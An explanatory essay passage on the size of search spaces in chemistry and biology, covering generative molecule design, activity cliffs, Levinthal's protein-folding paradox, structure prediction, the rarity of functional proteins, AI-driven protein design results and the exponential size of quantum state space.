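Generative models write new molecules instead of choosing from a list. Buehler and colleagues trained a neural network to fill in the elements and bonds of a bare carbon skeleton, and 97 per cent of its outputs were valid molecules. They then trained further networks on its output to produce more. Their evidence that the molecules could be useful is based on computed properties such as drug-likeness, and is weaker than a measured hit rate would be. They found very few close relatives of known drugs, since even 12 billion molecules are only 0.04 per cent of GDB-20.

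### Activity cliffs

In parts of chemical space, how well a molecule binds changes gradually as its structure changes. After finding five AmpC inhibitors in 2019, Lyu and colleagues tested 90 similar molecules that also scored well. Over half inhibited AmpC, compared with 11 per cent in the first round, and the best bound 3 to 17 times as tightly as the originals.

Elsewhere there are activity cliffs, where a small change to a molecule destroys its binding or greatly alters its effect. One promising D4 molecule was a mixture of four versions with the same bonds but different spatial arrangements. Lyu and colleagues had each version made separately, and one was among the most potent and selective D4 activators known. Another differed from it at a single carbon atom and favoured a different signal inside the cell. The two fitted the receptor almost identically in the docking model, so their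 scores did not predict this difference.

Cliffs make it risky to judge a group of molecules by one member. Lyu and colleagues tested this shortcut by docking only one representative from each group of similar molecules, which cut the computing 22-fold. The top 3,000 molecules in the full search included 47 confirmed binders. Their representatives ranked over a million places lower on average, and only two of the original active families remained. Mailhot and colleagues warn that ChemSTEP may also perform poorly where cliffs are common. Near a cliff, chemists may have to make and test the variants one by one, which is exhaustive search on a small scale.

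### Tests that only a body can perform

A molecule that binds to its target must still reach the right tissue, avoid harming the patient and treat the disease. A docking score doesn't measure any of this, though software can filter out some molecules with known toxic features. *Target discovery and drug design in the era of artificial intelligence* describes a funnel in which chemists have enumerated billions of compounds and tested millions, but regulators have approved only a tiny fraction. The cPLA2 search is an example of the early stages. The researchers tested 117 of 36 billion molecules, found 19 that worked and improved the best two. One of the resulting compounds reaches the brain in animals and reduces some signs of Alzheimer's disease in cultured cells, so it could be a starting point for a treatment.

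A simple formula shows why better docking has a limited effect on the total cost. Let a be the fraction of tested molecules that bind and b the fraction of binders that succeed in patients. Each successful drug then requires 1/b binders on average, and each binder requires 1/a tests. If a binding test costs $c_1$ and taking a binder through trials costs $c_2$, the expected cost per drug is

$$\frac{c_1}{ab} + \frac{c_2}{b}.$$

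Suppose, using invented figures, that one binder in ten succeeds in trials and that each trial costs 10,000 times as much as a binding test. With blind testing at the D4 rate of 1 in 305, one success takes an average of 3,050 binding tests and ten trials, which together cost as much as 103,050 binding tests. Docking raises the hit rate, a, to 0.24 and cuts the number of binding tests to about 42, but the total cost falls by only 3 per cent. A larger library may indirectly raise b, the share of binders that succeed, by supplying more potent or more selective binders, but most of the cost still depends on what happens in patients.

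A molecule's failure in patients can reveal more than a wrong key does. If the molecule blocks its target completely and the patients don't improve, the target is probably wrong, and chemists can abandon every other molecule designed to block it.

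## Why do proteins fold quickly despite Levinthal's count of conformations?

A protein has to fold before it can do its job or bind a drug. A cell builds it as a flexible chain of amino acids, which settles into a particular three-dimensional shape called its native structure. Many small proteins fold without help. If a chemist unfolds one and then restores its normal surroundings, it typically returns to the same shape within seconds, although the chain could take an astronomical number of other shapes, or conformations. The candidates in this search are all conformations of one sequence, unlike the 10^130 different sequences in the table of search sizes.

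### Levinthal's calculation

Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, considered a protein of 150 amino acids. Chemical bonds hold many of its atoms in fixed positions relative to their neighbours, which leaves about 450 independent movements, 300 of them rotations. Levinthal put the number of conformations at 10^300, as ten settings for each rotation would give. A protein that folds in a few seconds has time to try at most about 10^8 of them.

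The count depends on how finely one divides the angles, but even low estimates are far too large for exhaustive search. *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* (Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues) allows only two conformations per amino acid. A chain of 100 amino acids then has about 10^30 conformations, and trying one every picosecond (a trillionth of a second) would take over ten billion years. Karplus (1997) starts from 10^70 conformations and gets a search time of 10^52 years.

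This mismatch became known as Levinthal's paradox, though Levinthal had an explanation for it. Amino acids that are close together on the chain quickly form stable local structures, and these guide the rest of the folding.

Levinthal also doubted that the native structure must be the most stable one possible. It need only be stable enough to survive in a cell. The evidence came from mutant bacteria whose version of an enzyme formed only below 37°C but, once formed, withstood 90°C. If the enzyme always settled into its most stable state, it should also have formed at the higher temperatures. However, the slowest step in forming the enzyme was the pairing of two finished chains, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how a single chain folds.

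### What a small bias does

Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, calculated how much guidance a chain needs. Their model has N bonds, each of which is either correct or in one of ν incorrect settings. The bonds switch independently, from correct to incorrect at a rate k₀ and back at a rate k₁. An incorrect setting costs an extra energy U. At temperature T, the ratio of the two rates is

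$$K = \frac{k_0}{k_1} = \nu e^{-U/k_BT},$$

where $k_BT$ is roughly the energy of random thermal motion. For a long chain, the average time until every bond is correct at once is approximately

$$\tau \approx \frac{1}{Nk_0}(1+K)^N.$$

Each bond is correct a fraction 1/(1 + K) of the time, so the whole chain is correct a fraction 1/(1 + K)^N of the time. The factor Nk₀ sets how fast the chain changes. The table applies the formula to 100 bonds with two incorrect settings each, using Zwanzig and colleagues' value of k₁, a billion per second.

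| Energy penalty U | (1 + K)^100 | Average time to the correct structure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^47 | 8 × 10^28 years |
| 1 $k_BT$ | 9 × 10^23 | 380,000 years |
| 2 $k_BT$ | 2.5 × 10^10 | about 1 second |
| 3 $k_BT$ | 1.3 × 10^4 | about 1.3 microseconds |

With no penalty, the first number is 3^100, the count of all conformations, and the chain searches blindly. A penalty of 2 $k_BT$ is small by chemical standards but reduces the search time by a factor of more than 10^36. Similarly, the badly designed cipher gave a nearly correct output for a nearly correct key, so an attacker could fix one bit at a time.

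The model leaves out a lot, including the extra stability that a real protein must gain when its whole structure fits together. At 2 $k_BT$, all 100 bonds in the model are correct for only about one part in 25 billion of the time, whereas a real protein stays folded. Folding time in the model also still grows exponentially with chain length. A chain of 300 bonds would need about six trillion years to fold at 2 $k_BT$, though only around 80 seconds at 3 $k_BT$.

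Another solution is to count arrangements of larger pieces. In *Protein folding*, Rose credits the physicist Alexei Finkelstein with showing that the paradox disappears if the count starts from helices and other local structures instead of a random chain. Suppose 100 amino acids first form ten stiff pieces joined by nine hinges. If each hinge has ten settings, there are 10^9 arrangements. A chain that tried one every nanosecond could try them all in a second.

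### Golf courses and funnels

In a protein's energy landscape, the candidates are conformations, each scored by its free energy (lower is more stable), and neighbours differ by a small movement. Bryngelson and colleagues compare the landscape in Levinthal's argument to a flat golf course with a single hole. They argue that a real protein's landscape is more like a funnel, because energy tends to fall as the chain comes to resemble its native structure.

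The number of available conformations also shrinks as the chain packs together. A loose chain has three to five backbone conformations per amino acid, but a tightly packed one has about 1.5. For 100 amino acids, packing alone cuts the total from at least 5 × 10^47 to about 4 × 10^17.

Levinthal proposed that folding follows a pathway, which he defined in *Are There Pathways for Protein Folding?* (1968) as a fixed sequence of events. Dill and Chan (1997), in *From Levinthal to pathways to funnels*, object that an unfolded protein has no single starting point. They compare the molecules to skiers scattered over a mountainside who all reach the same valley by different routes. In their view, the paradox results from assuming a flat energy landscape.

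Experiments show that some proteins pass through only a tiny fraction of their possible conformations before folding. *Methionine in a protein hydrophobic core drives tight interactions* gives a theoretical minimum folding time of N/100 microseconds for a chain of N amino acids. It also reports that an altered 137-amino-acid piece of a spider-silk protein folds in 1.9 microseconds, close to its minimum of about 1.4. In that time, at one conformation per picosecond, the chain would pass through about two million of at least 2^137 (1.7 × 10^41) possible conformations. Other proteins fold much more slowly, and *Life in Phases* reports folding times of up to hours for large ones.

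### Watching proteins fold in a computer

*How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen, 2011) reports simulations of 12 small proteins, each 10 to 80 amino acids long, on a supercomputer built for the purpose. The program calculated the forces on every atom of the protein and the surrounding water. Eleven proteins folded into their known structures. The twelfth was unstable, so the researchers replaced it with a related protein that did fold. In about eight milliseconds of simulated time, they saw over 400 foldings and unfoldings.

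The folding routes varied less than the comparison to scattered skiers suggests. In nine of the 11 proteins large enough to analyse, the different routes shared more than 60 per cent of the native contacts formed at any stage. The other two each had two distinct routes. Levinthal's idea of a pathway is therefore fairly accurate for small proteins, even if the landscape is a funnel. The energy barriers were also low, at under 4.5 $k_BT$, and three proteins had no detectable barrier.

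These simulations help to answer the objection that the funnel theory may only restate the fact that proteins fold quickly, rather than explain it. Zwanzig and colleagues assumed a bias towards the correct structure without showing that real chains have one. In the simulations, one set of general physical forces guided all 12 proteins without a separate bias towards each native structure. Even the unfolded chains contained short-lived helices and sheets, and the parts that most often took their native form tended to settle first, much as Levinthal had proposed.

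The funnel theory also makes testable predictions. Plotkin and Wolynes (2003) describe a rival "buffed" landscape, in which the overall bias toward the folded structure is weak but the barriers between conformations are unusually low. The folded structure of such a protein would compete with a few very different low-energy structures instead of a large set of unfolded ones, so the protein should unfold less abruptly when heated than one with a funneled landscape.

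### Chains without a funnel

A chain with a random sequence usually has no strong bias towards one structure. Bryngelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two model chains, each made of 27 beads of two types on a cubic grid. When two beads touch, the energy falls by 3 units if they are the same type and by 1 if they differ. The most compact shape is a cube with 28 contacts.

The first chain's best conformation has only strong contacts and an energy of −84. Conformations with slightly higher energy are similar to it, and one at −78 shares 26 of its 28 contacts. The second chain's best conformation has four weak contacts and an energy of −76, but another at −72 shares only nine contacts with it. A chain caught there has to undo most of its structure before it can reach the best conformation. Physicists call this conflict between contacts frustration.

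The random energy model takes frustration to its extreme by giving each conformation an energy drawn independently at random. The energy of one conformation then reveals nothing about any other, which makes this an unstructured search. Bryngelson and Wolynes used the model for random chains, and for the parts of a real protein that are not yet in their native arrangement. On such a landscape, the typical time to escape from a trap is

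$$t \approx t_0\, e^{(\Delta E/k_BT)^2},$$

where $t_0$ is the time for one large movement and $\Delta E$ measures how widely the energies vary. Doubling $\Delta E$ from 2 to 4 $k_BT$ raises the exponential factor from 55 to about nine million. Below a certain temperature, the chain behaves like a glass and stays stuck in a few low-energy conformations. The escape time then approaches $t_0$ multiplied by the number of compact conformations, so Levinthal's exhaustive search returns in a smaller space. With 4 × 10^17 conformations and a billion tries a second, it would take about 13 years.

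Natural proteins have some frustration too, but evolution has favoured sequences with little of it. Levinthal guessed in 1969 that a random sequence of 150 amino acids probably wouldn't fold into one structure. In later experiments, random and designed sequences usually had several folded structures, which supported his guess.

Computer scientists have also proved that finding the lowest-energy structure of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard, even in simple models with beads on a grid. A fast method for every sequence would also give fast methods for a large family of other hard problems, and nobody knows of one. But these proofs concern the worst case, and a protein that could not fold in a reasonable time would be useless to a cell. Bryngelson and colleagues point out that natural proteins could avoid the difficulty if evolution selected sequences whose lowest-energy structure is easy to reach,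 or if the chain settles into a structure that is stable enough without having the lowest energy.

Misfolding diseases suggest that the folding funnel leads some proteins to a structure they can reach quickly, but not to the most stable structure available to many copies together. In prion diseases such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a normal protein takes on an abnormal shape and causes other copies to do the same. The misfolded copies stack into fibres, which can be more stable than the normal protein. The normal shape can still last for decades because a high energy barrier separates it from the fibres.

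### Predicting the structure without the folding

Predicting a protein's native structure is a different problem from explaining how it folds. *Principles and Overview of Sampling Methods for Modeling Macromolecular Structure and Dynamics* points out that a prediction method need not resemble the physical process. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's 2020 structure prediction program, relies heavily on evidence that plays no part in physical folding.

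Much of this evidence comes from evolution. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein. A mutation that makes one larger may damage the structure unless another mutation makes its partner smaller, so the two positions tend to change together. AlphaFold2 lines up the sequences of related proteins from many species, and its neural network uses these paired changes to infer which parts are close together in space. The network learned from experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, as PDB-101's *Exploring Structural Biology with Computed Structure Models (CSMs)* explains. AlphaFold2 can also use the known structure of a related protein as a template.

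Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now contains over 260 million predictions. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an even larger collection from another program, ESMFold2.

The main test of these methods is CASP, a competition held every two years in which teams predict structures that experimenters have not yet published. At CASP16 in 2024, each single-protein target had at least one prediction with the right overall fold, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) conclude that most predictions for single proteins are probably as close to experiment as measurement errors allow. Most of the remaining difficulties involve large proteins.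 The best prediction scored below 90 out of 100 for 21 of 54 targets, and only three of those came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

The structures of proteins bound together in complexes are harder to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes over 30 per cent of the complexes as highly challenging, particularly antibodies attached to their targets, and each team got only about a quarter of the challenging ones right. An antibody and its target usually have no long shared history of matching mutations, so programs lack that evolutionary evidence. Programs also had difficulty with proteins that switch between several shapes. For RNA, which has far fewer known structures to learn from, neural networks did no better than older methods, and almost all predictions were poor unless a similar structure was already known.

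Where evolutionary evidence is weak, some teams generate many candidate structures and try to pick the best. One team at CASP16 combined this with a physics-based docking program and had impressive results on antibodies, though it did poorly on three of eight targets. More candidates alone helped less, since the organisers gave all teams about 8,000 extra models for many of the targets, and these improved some of the weaker teams' results but generally not the best ones.

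CASP (2026) said progress had reached a plateau and focused its 2026 competition, CASP17, on areas where neural networks still fail. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including antibody and other immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their answers. The rankings don't show how many of the immune complexes the system predicted correctly.

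## How rare are working proteins, and how do design programs find them?

AlphaFold2 and similar programs predict a protein's structure from its sequence. Protein designers instead start with what a protein should do, such as block a virus or break down a pesticide, and need a sequence that does it. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20^100, or about 1.3 × 10^130, possible sequences. *A Strategy for Combinatorial Cavity Design in De Novo Proteins* points out that one molecule of each would take up more space than the known universe.

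As with drug-like molecules, the difficulty of blind search depends on p, the fraction of candidates that work. Published estimates of p for proteins range from about 1 in a million to 1 in 10^77.

### Fishing in random libraries

The most direct way to measure p is to make a huge number of random proteins and count the ones that work. Keefe and Szostak did this in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001). They made 6 × 10^12 proteins, each with 80 random amino acids and attached to the RNA that encodes it. They kept the proteins that stuck to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, used the attached RNA to make more of them, and repeated the process. They found four ATP-binding proteins that seem unrelated to each other or to any natural protein.

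Four in 6 × 10^12 is about one in 1.5 trillion. Szostak gave ASBMB Today a higher frequency, around one in 100 billion, presumably because this kind of selection loses many binders. But early in the selection the proteins apparently relied on their RNA tails to help hold the ATP, so proteins that can bind ATP without that help may be rarer.

Proteins that can do simpler tasks are more common. *Molecular Diversity Required for the Formation of Autocatalytic Sets* describes an experiment by George Smith with 22 million viruses that carried random peptides (short protein fragments) on their coats. Sixteen different peptides, or roughly one in a million, stuck to a particular antibody. According to *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins*, about one in 10^8 random peptides of 50 amino acids can lodge in a cell membrane and block the uptake of an antibiotic. The same paper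 argues that true enzymes are far rarer, and that no random library has produced one that needs a precisely shaped active site.

That absence is weak evidence about how rare such enzymes are. If a screen of 10^13 sequences finds nothing, p is probably below about 3 in 10^13, but it could be 1 in 10^15 or 1 in 10^77.

### Working outward from a known enzyme

For rarer functions, researchers estimate the frequency by starting with a working protein, changing parts of it at random and counting how many variants still work. *Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* (2007), a post on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, reviews several such estimates. Taylor and colleagues got 1 in 10^24 for chorismate mutase, an enzyme of 93 amino acids. An earlier study got about 1 in 10^63 for a DNA-binding protein of nearly the same length.

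Douglas Axe's estimate of 1 in 10^77 comes from experiments on a 153-amino-acid part of an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin. Natural enzymes often tolerate many mutations because they are more stable than they need to be. To remove this extra stability, Axe first made a weakened version that differed from the natural enzyme at 22 per cent of its positions and worked at 25°C but not at higher temperatures. He then randomized four clusters of ten amino acids, one cluster at a time, while keeping the pattern of water-repelling and water-attracting positions. About 3 variants in 10,000 let bacteria survive a low dose of antibiotic in two of the clusters, about 1 in 100,000 did in the third, and none did in the fourth.

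From these results, Axe calculated that a random change at any one position had on average a 0.38 chance of being acceptable. For all 153 positions, this gives

$$0.38^{153} \approx 10^{-64}.$$

Most sequences don't have a suitable pattern of water-repelling positions, and most folds don't suit the function. Allowing for both, Axe concluded that as few as 1 in 10^77 sequences might perform the function.

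The calculation extends results from 40 positions to all 153, and small errors in the average change the result enormously. If the average were 0.5, the first figure would be 10^-46, 18 orders of magnitude higher. The Panda's Thumb post also objects that Axe's starting enzyme was exceptionally fragile, so its sensitivity to mutation is poor evidence about the natural enzyme. Several unrelated families of enzymes destroy the same antibiotics, and others may be undiscovered. Axe's final figure allows for other folds, but that allowance is estimated rather than measured.

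Advocates of intelligent design cite Axe's figure of 1 in 10^77 as evidence that evolution could not have found new proteins, and the post is a reply to them. Their argument treats evolution as a blind search, but new enzymes usually develop from related ones that already work. For a blind search, the figure is best read as a pessimistic estimate of the chance that each try finds a protein with one demanding function.

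### What a blind screen could reach

The largest random libraries contain about 10^13 sequences, according to *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein*. Multiplying that number by each frequency gives the number of working proteins such a library should contain.

| Function | Amino acids | Estimated frequency | Expected number in 10^13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticking to a particular antibody | short peptide | 1 in 10^6 | 10 million |
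| Blocking uptake of an antibiotic | 50 | 1 in 10^8 | 100,000 |
| Binding ATP | 80 | 1 in 10^11 | 100 |
| Chorismate mutase activity | 93 | 1 in 10^24 | 10^-11 |
| Binding DNA at a specific site | 92 | 1 in 10^63 | 10^-50 |
| Destroying penicillin | 153 | 1 in 10^77 | 10^-64 |

Blind screening can therefore find simple binders, but has almost no chance of finding the enzymes. To expect one success, chemists would need about 17 kilograms of random protein at Taylor's frequency, and more than the mass of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe at Axe's.

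The estimates differ so much partly because they are for different functions. A protein can bind ATP with any pocket that grips it, while an enzyme must also hold several chemical groups in exact positions. If every position were as tolerant of substitutions as in chorismate mutase, about 1 in 10^39 sequences of 153 amino acids would work, so length would account for about 15 of the 53 orders of magnitude between Taylor's figure and Axe's. The threshold for success also affects the count, since gentler washing in Smith's experiment would have left more peptides attached. Experiments that start from one known protein miss solutions that look nothing like it, whereas random libraries include them.

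Working proteins are rare but still numerous. There are about 10^199 possible sequences of 153 amino acids, so even at Axe's frequency, some 10^122 of them would destroy penicillin.

Chemists can raise p considerably with a little knowledge of folding. Most proteins bury their water-repelling amino acids and expose the others. If this rule leaves ten suitable amino acids at each of 100 positions, the number of sequences falls from 10^130 to 10^100, and a much larger share of the remaining sequences should fold. *Selection of a promiscuous minimalist cAMP phosphodiesterase from a library* describes an enzyme found in a library of designed sequences, and notes that fully random sequences rarely fold into ordered, soluble structures.

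### Choosing a shape, then a sequence

Modern design programs use far more of this structure. A common method has four steps:

1. RFdiffusion, a neural network from the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, places amino acids at random around the target and moves them, step by step, into a plausible protein backbone. It learned to do this by removing random noise from known structures.
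2. ProteinMPNN, another network, proposes a sequence that should fold into this backbone.
3. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold2 predicts how the sequence will fold and bind. The designers discard sequences whose predicted structure doesn't match the plan.
4. A laboratory makes and tests the best of the remaining designs.

ProteinMPNN picks amino acids one at a time, based on the backbone and the amino acids already chosen. For a chain of 100 amino acids, it compares 20 options 100 times, or 2,000 in all, instead of 20^100 complete sequences. This works because a partial sequence contains useful information about which amino acid should come next.

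BindCraft runs a structure predictor in reverse. It starts with a rough sequence, calculates how a small change at each position would affect the predicted binding, adjusts all the positions together and repeats. Each calculation guides the search as "higher" or "lower" does in the guessing game, except that it covers every position at once and can be wrong.

Protein language models learn from sequences alone, by predicting missing amino acids. ESM3, one such model, produced a working green fluorescent protein that shares only 58 per cent of its sequence with the nearest known fluorescent protein. Its successor, ESMC, was trained on about 2.8 billion natural sequences, according to Biohub (2026), the research organization that released it. Evolution tends to preserve proteins that work, so patterns in these sequences are indirect evidence about which untested sequences will work.

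These programs can also produce designs that score well only because of errors in the scoring, much as docking programs promote molecules with misleadingly good scores. *The Communal Brain Behind RFD4-Proteina* (Institute for Protein Design, 2026) describes an example. While developing their latest program with Nvidia, researchers made a change that raised its standard computer scores, but protein designers noticed that the program had begun to produce overly long helices. The training data had always contained such helices, but earlier programs had been unable to make them. Removing those examples fixed the problem and kept most of the improvement.

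### How many designs bind

Early attempts to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, required laboratories to test between 10,000 and 100,000 designs, according to *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026). The number has since fallen. In the paper, two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, received the names of 16 target proteins, a long set of instructions and money for computing. They chose where on each target the proteins should bind, ran publicly available design programs, including RFdiffusion and BindCraft, and delivered 30 designs per target in each campaign.

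Two outside laboratories tested the designs without knowing which model had made them or how it had ranked them. One target clumped and gave no usable results. Against the other 15 targets, 354 of 1,320 designs bound, or 27 per cent. In an earlier public collection, 391 of 3,532 designs bound, or about 11 per cent. On RBX1, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction, 28 of the models' 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in a recent open competition.

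Some targets remained much harder than others. None of the designs bound to maltose-binding protein, a common laboratory protein. If each design had a 27 per cent chance of binding, even 30 designs would all fail only about once in 12,000 attempts.

Other groups reported similar or higher rates in 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a rate of nearly 50 per cent for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Antibody designs have generally had lower rates than small, compact binders. 量子位's *19个项目18个成功，6个GPCR靶点全获命中！国产AI制药再破技术天花板* (2026) reports that a Chinese company's program, MMDesign, found at least one binder in 18 of 19 projects on nanobodies (small antibodies) and ring-shaped peptides.

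| Designs | Targets | Share that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Small proteins, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | 15 | 27% |
| Binders, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 12 | nearly 50% |
| Small proteins, Biohub | 5 | 36–88% |
| Antibody-derived designs, Biohub | 5 | 15–29% |
| Nanobodies and ring-shaped peptides, MMDesign | 18 | 31% |

The rows can't be ranked fairly, because the groups chose different targets and the developers reported their own results. In every row, though, a laboratory now needs to test only a handful of designs, on average, to find a binder. At a success rate of 27 per cent, the average is fewer than four.

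The effective search size is larger than this, because the programs evaluate most candidates before any are tested in the laboratory. MMDesign generated tens of thousands of candidates per project and sent between 9 and 50 to the laboratory. That is still far fewer candidates than the 10^11 random sequences needed to find one ATP binder, even though binding a chosen site on a protein is arguably harder. Searching by computer is also cheap. In Shanehsazzadeh's study, a campaign against a single target had a computing budget of $10,000.

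### Designing enzymes

An enzyme must bind the reacting molecule and hold it in place, stabilize it through one or more intermediate stages, and then release the product. Designers usually start from the active site, the few amino acids that carry out the reaction, and have a program build a protein around it.

Earlier programs required the designer to decide where in the sequence those amino acids should go. RFdiffusion2 chooses their positions itself. One of its developers, Krishna, told Chemistry World that there are "so many different solutions" and that the program can explore all of them. The Institute for Protein Design's *Introducing RFdiffusion2* reports that the program solved all 41 problems in a computer benchmark, while the best earlier tool solved 16. Laboratory tests found active enzymes for five reactions among its designs, with fewer than 100 designs tested for each.

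One such test involved a set of zinc-containing enzymes. In the second round, 85 of 96 designs dissolved properly and 11, or about one in nine, were clearly active, according to the newsletter Plenty of Room. No fully random library is known to have produced this kind of function. The best design had a catalytic efficiency of 53,000 per molar per second, a measure of how fast an enzyme works when its starting material is scarce. *Computational design of serine hydrolases*, by Lauko, Pellock and colleagues, reports 220,000 for a design with a different type of active site.

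Those efficiencies are similar to an average natural enzyme's, but the fastest natural enzymes are more than a thousand times more efficient. Many designs have also been tested on molecules that break apart easily, which makes the designs look better than they are. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Enzymes* attributes the gap mainly to movement. Designers can place the reactive groups in a good starting position, but a fast enzyme must also change shape in the right order as the reaction proceeds.

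RFD4-Proteina, released in October 2026, addresses part of this problem by refining a protein's sequence and structure together with the structures of the molecules around it. The Institute for Protein Design's *RFD4-Proteina* explains that the program can also use more computation on difficult designs, guiding its search with estimates of geometry and energy. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) reports success rates five to ten times higher than before on computer benchmarks. It also quotes a researcher who took a few days to design a pesticide-degrading enzyme many times better than one that had previously taken months. The University of Manchester's *Manchester helps validate AI protein design breakthrough* describes how chemists are now testing designed enzymes on industrial problems, including a key step in making the HIV drug lenacapavir.

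### Missing data or missing structure?

Functions with no natural relatives are harder still to design for, because designers often don't know what the active site should look like. FutureHouse, a research organization, describes a program called DISCO that doesn't need an active site specified in advance. It models the protein together with the reacting molecule partway through the reaction, and generates an active site in the process. Researchers used it to design enzymes for carbene transfer, a type of reaction with no known counterpart in nature.

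This result suggests that the regularities these programs learn extend beyond the proteins that evolution happened to produce. Work on improving existing enzymes also provides evidence that the search space has structure. Chemists have often made weak designed enzymes much faster by repeatedly mutating them and keeping the best variants, which would not work if each variant's activity were unrelated to the activity of similar variants.

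Public archives contain many static protein structures but few that show an enzyme in the middle of a reaction, and researchers have measured the activity of only a tiny fraction of known sequences. Better data or more accurate simulations of reactions could therefore help design programs a great deal, at least for reactions that some natural enzyme already catalyzes quickly.

For an entirely new reaction, nobody knows p or how much researchers could learn from a near miss. If a reaction needs four chemical groups in exact positions, a design with three of them right may show no detectable activity, so laboratory tests couldn't distinguish it from a design with none right. The zinc enzymes improved after researchers studied an active design from the first round, but researchers working on a new reaction would first have to find a design with at least faint activity.

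## Does the exponential size of quantum state space make chemistry intractable?

More accurate simulations of reactions would help enzyme designers. A reaction depends on how electrons move between atoms, and electrons obey quantum mechanics. Chemists routinely calculate the energies of molecules with thousands of electrons, even though a complete quantum description of a few dozen electrons can contain more numbers than any computer could store.

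### One state, many numbers

The simplest quantum object is a particle with two levels, labelled 0 and 1, which can be in a combination of both. Two such particles have four joint patterns (00, 01, 10 and 11). Each pattern has a number called an amplitude, whose squared size is the probability of observing that pattern. Every extra particle doubles the number of patterns, so describing n particles can take up to 2^n numbers. Independent particles take far fewer, because each amplitude is then a product of one number per particle. Particles whose joint state can't be split up in this way are entangled.

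Electrons in a molecule occupy orbitals. Each orbital has room for one electron of each of the two spins, so it counts as two two-level particles. Fixing the number of electrons rules out some patterns, but not enough to help much. With 25 electrons of each spin in 50 orbitals, the number of patterns is

$$\binom{50}{25}^2 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{28}.$$

| Orbitals | Patterns with any number of electrons | Patterns when half full |
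|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 3.4 × 10^10 |
| 50 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.6 × 10^28 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10^60 | 1.0 × 10^58 |

Chemists usually want the ground state, which has the lowest possible energy and typically mixes many of these patterns at once. The task is to find the right amplitudes, not to try the patterns one by one, and the energy guides the search. Every trial state has an energy at or above that of the true ground state, so a change that lowers the energy is an improvement, whereas a wrong AES key gives no such guidance. The difficulty at 50 orbitals is that there are too many amplitudes to write down.

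### Kohn's wall and Poulin's corner

Kohn (1999), in *Nobel Lecture*, called this difficulty an "exponential wall". Each electron has three coordinates, and Kohn assumed that describing how the state varies along each takes p numbers, where p is between 3 and 10. N electrons then need p^(3N) numbers. With p = 3, a computer that can handle a billion numbers can deal with only six electrons, or perhaps 20 with clever methods. A hundred electrons need 3^300 numbers, or about 10^143. Kohn gives 10^150, but warns that only the rough exponent matters.

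Kohn also showed that a good approximation for one small molecule becomes a poor one for many copies, when judged by its overlap with the exact state. Suppose an approximate state for a ten-electron molecule has an overlap of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The overlap falls to 0.99^100, or 0.37, for 100 separate copies and to about 0.00004 for 1,000, although the energy per molecule is exactly as accurate as before. Kohn concluded that the full state of more than about a thousand electrons isn't a legitimate scientific concept, and that chemists should calculate quantities such as the energy and the electron density directly.

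Most of the states that the wall counts also never occur. Poulin, Qarry and colleagues (2011), in *Quantum simulation of time-dependent Hamiltonians and the convenient illusion of Hilbert space*, considered all the states that particles can reach from a simple starting state, if only a few particles interact at a time and the process doesn't take exponentially long. They proved that a fairly short sequence of standard quantum operations can imitate any such process, and then counted the sequences. For 100 two-level particles, ten kinds of operation and a million steps, there are at most

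$$(10 \times 100^2)^{1{,}000{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000{,}000}$$

sequences. Covering the whole space of states to within a tolerance of 0.1 would take very roughly 10^(2.5 × 10^30) points. The reachable states therefore fill a minute corner of the space.

However, the proof doesn't provide a way to calculate anything. The corner of state space is still enormous, and an ordinary computer may be unable to follow a short sequence of quantum operations efficiently, so chemists need more specific structure to do their calculations.

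### Shorter descriptions

One such structure is limited entanglement. In many ground states, the entanglement between a region and its surroundings grows with the region's boundary instead of its volume, which physicists call an area law. The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) takes advantage of this by arranging the orbitals in a line and capping D, the number of linked patterns that can connect the two sides of any cut. A line of 100 two-level particles then needs about 200 × D² numbers. With D = 100, that is two million, compared with about 10^30 for the full state. A ground state with little entanglement needs a far smaller D than an arbitrary state, which could need 2^50.

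Coupled cluster methods rely on weak correlation. They start from one pattern of occupied orbitals and add corrections in which one, two or more electrons move to other orbitals. They treat most larger rearrangements as combinations of small, independent ones. The running time of the standard version, CCSD(T), grows as about the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the time by about 128.

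Even seventh-power scaling is avoidable when distant electrons barely affect each other. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that the computing time for a local version of CCSD(T) grew almost in proportion to length on chains of 20 to 120 carbon atoms. In chains short enough to compare with experiment, the error per carbon atom stayed about the same.

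Density functional theory goes further and replaces the many-electron state with the electron density, which depends on only three coordinates however many electrons there are. Kohn and Pierre Hohenberg proved in 1964 that the density determines the ground-state energy. In 1999, Kohn estimated that computing time grew as between the second and third power of the number of atoms, and he expected methods that would scale linearly. But nobody knows the exact formula that turns a density into an energy, and the approximations can disagree. Researchers have begun to train neural networks to find better ones.

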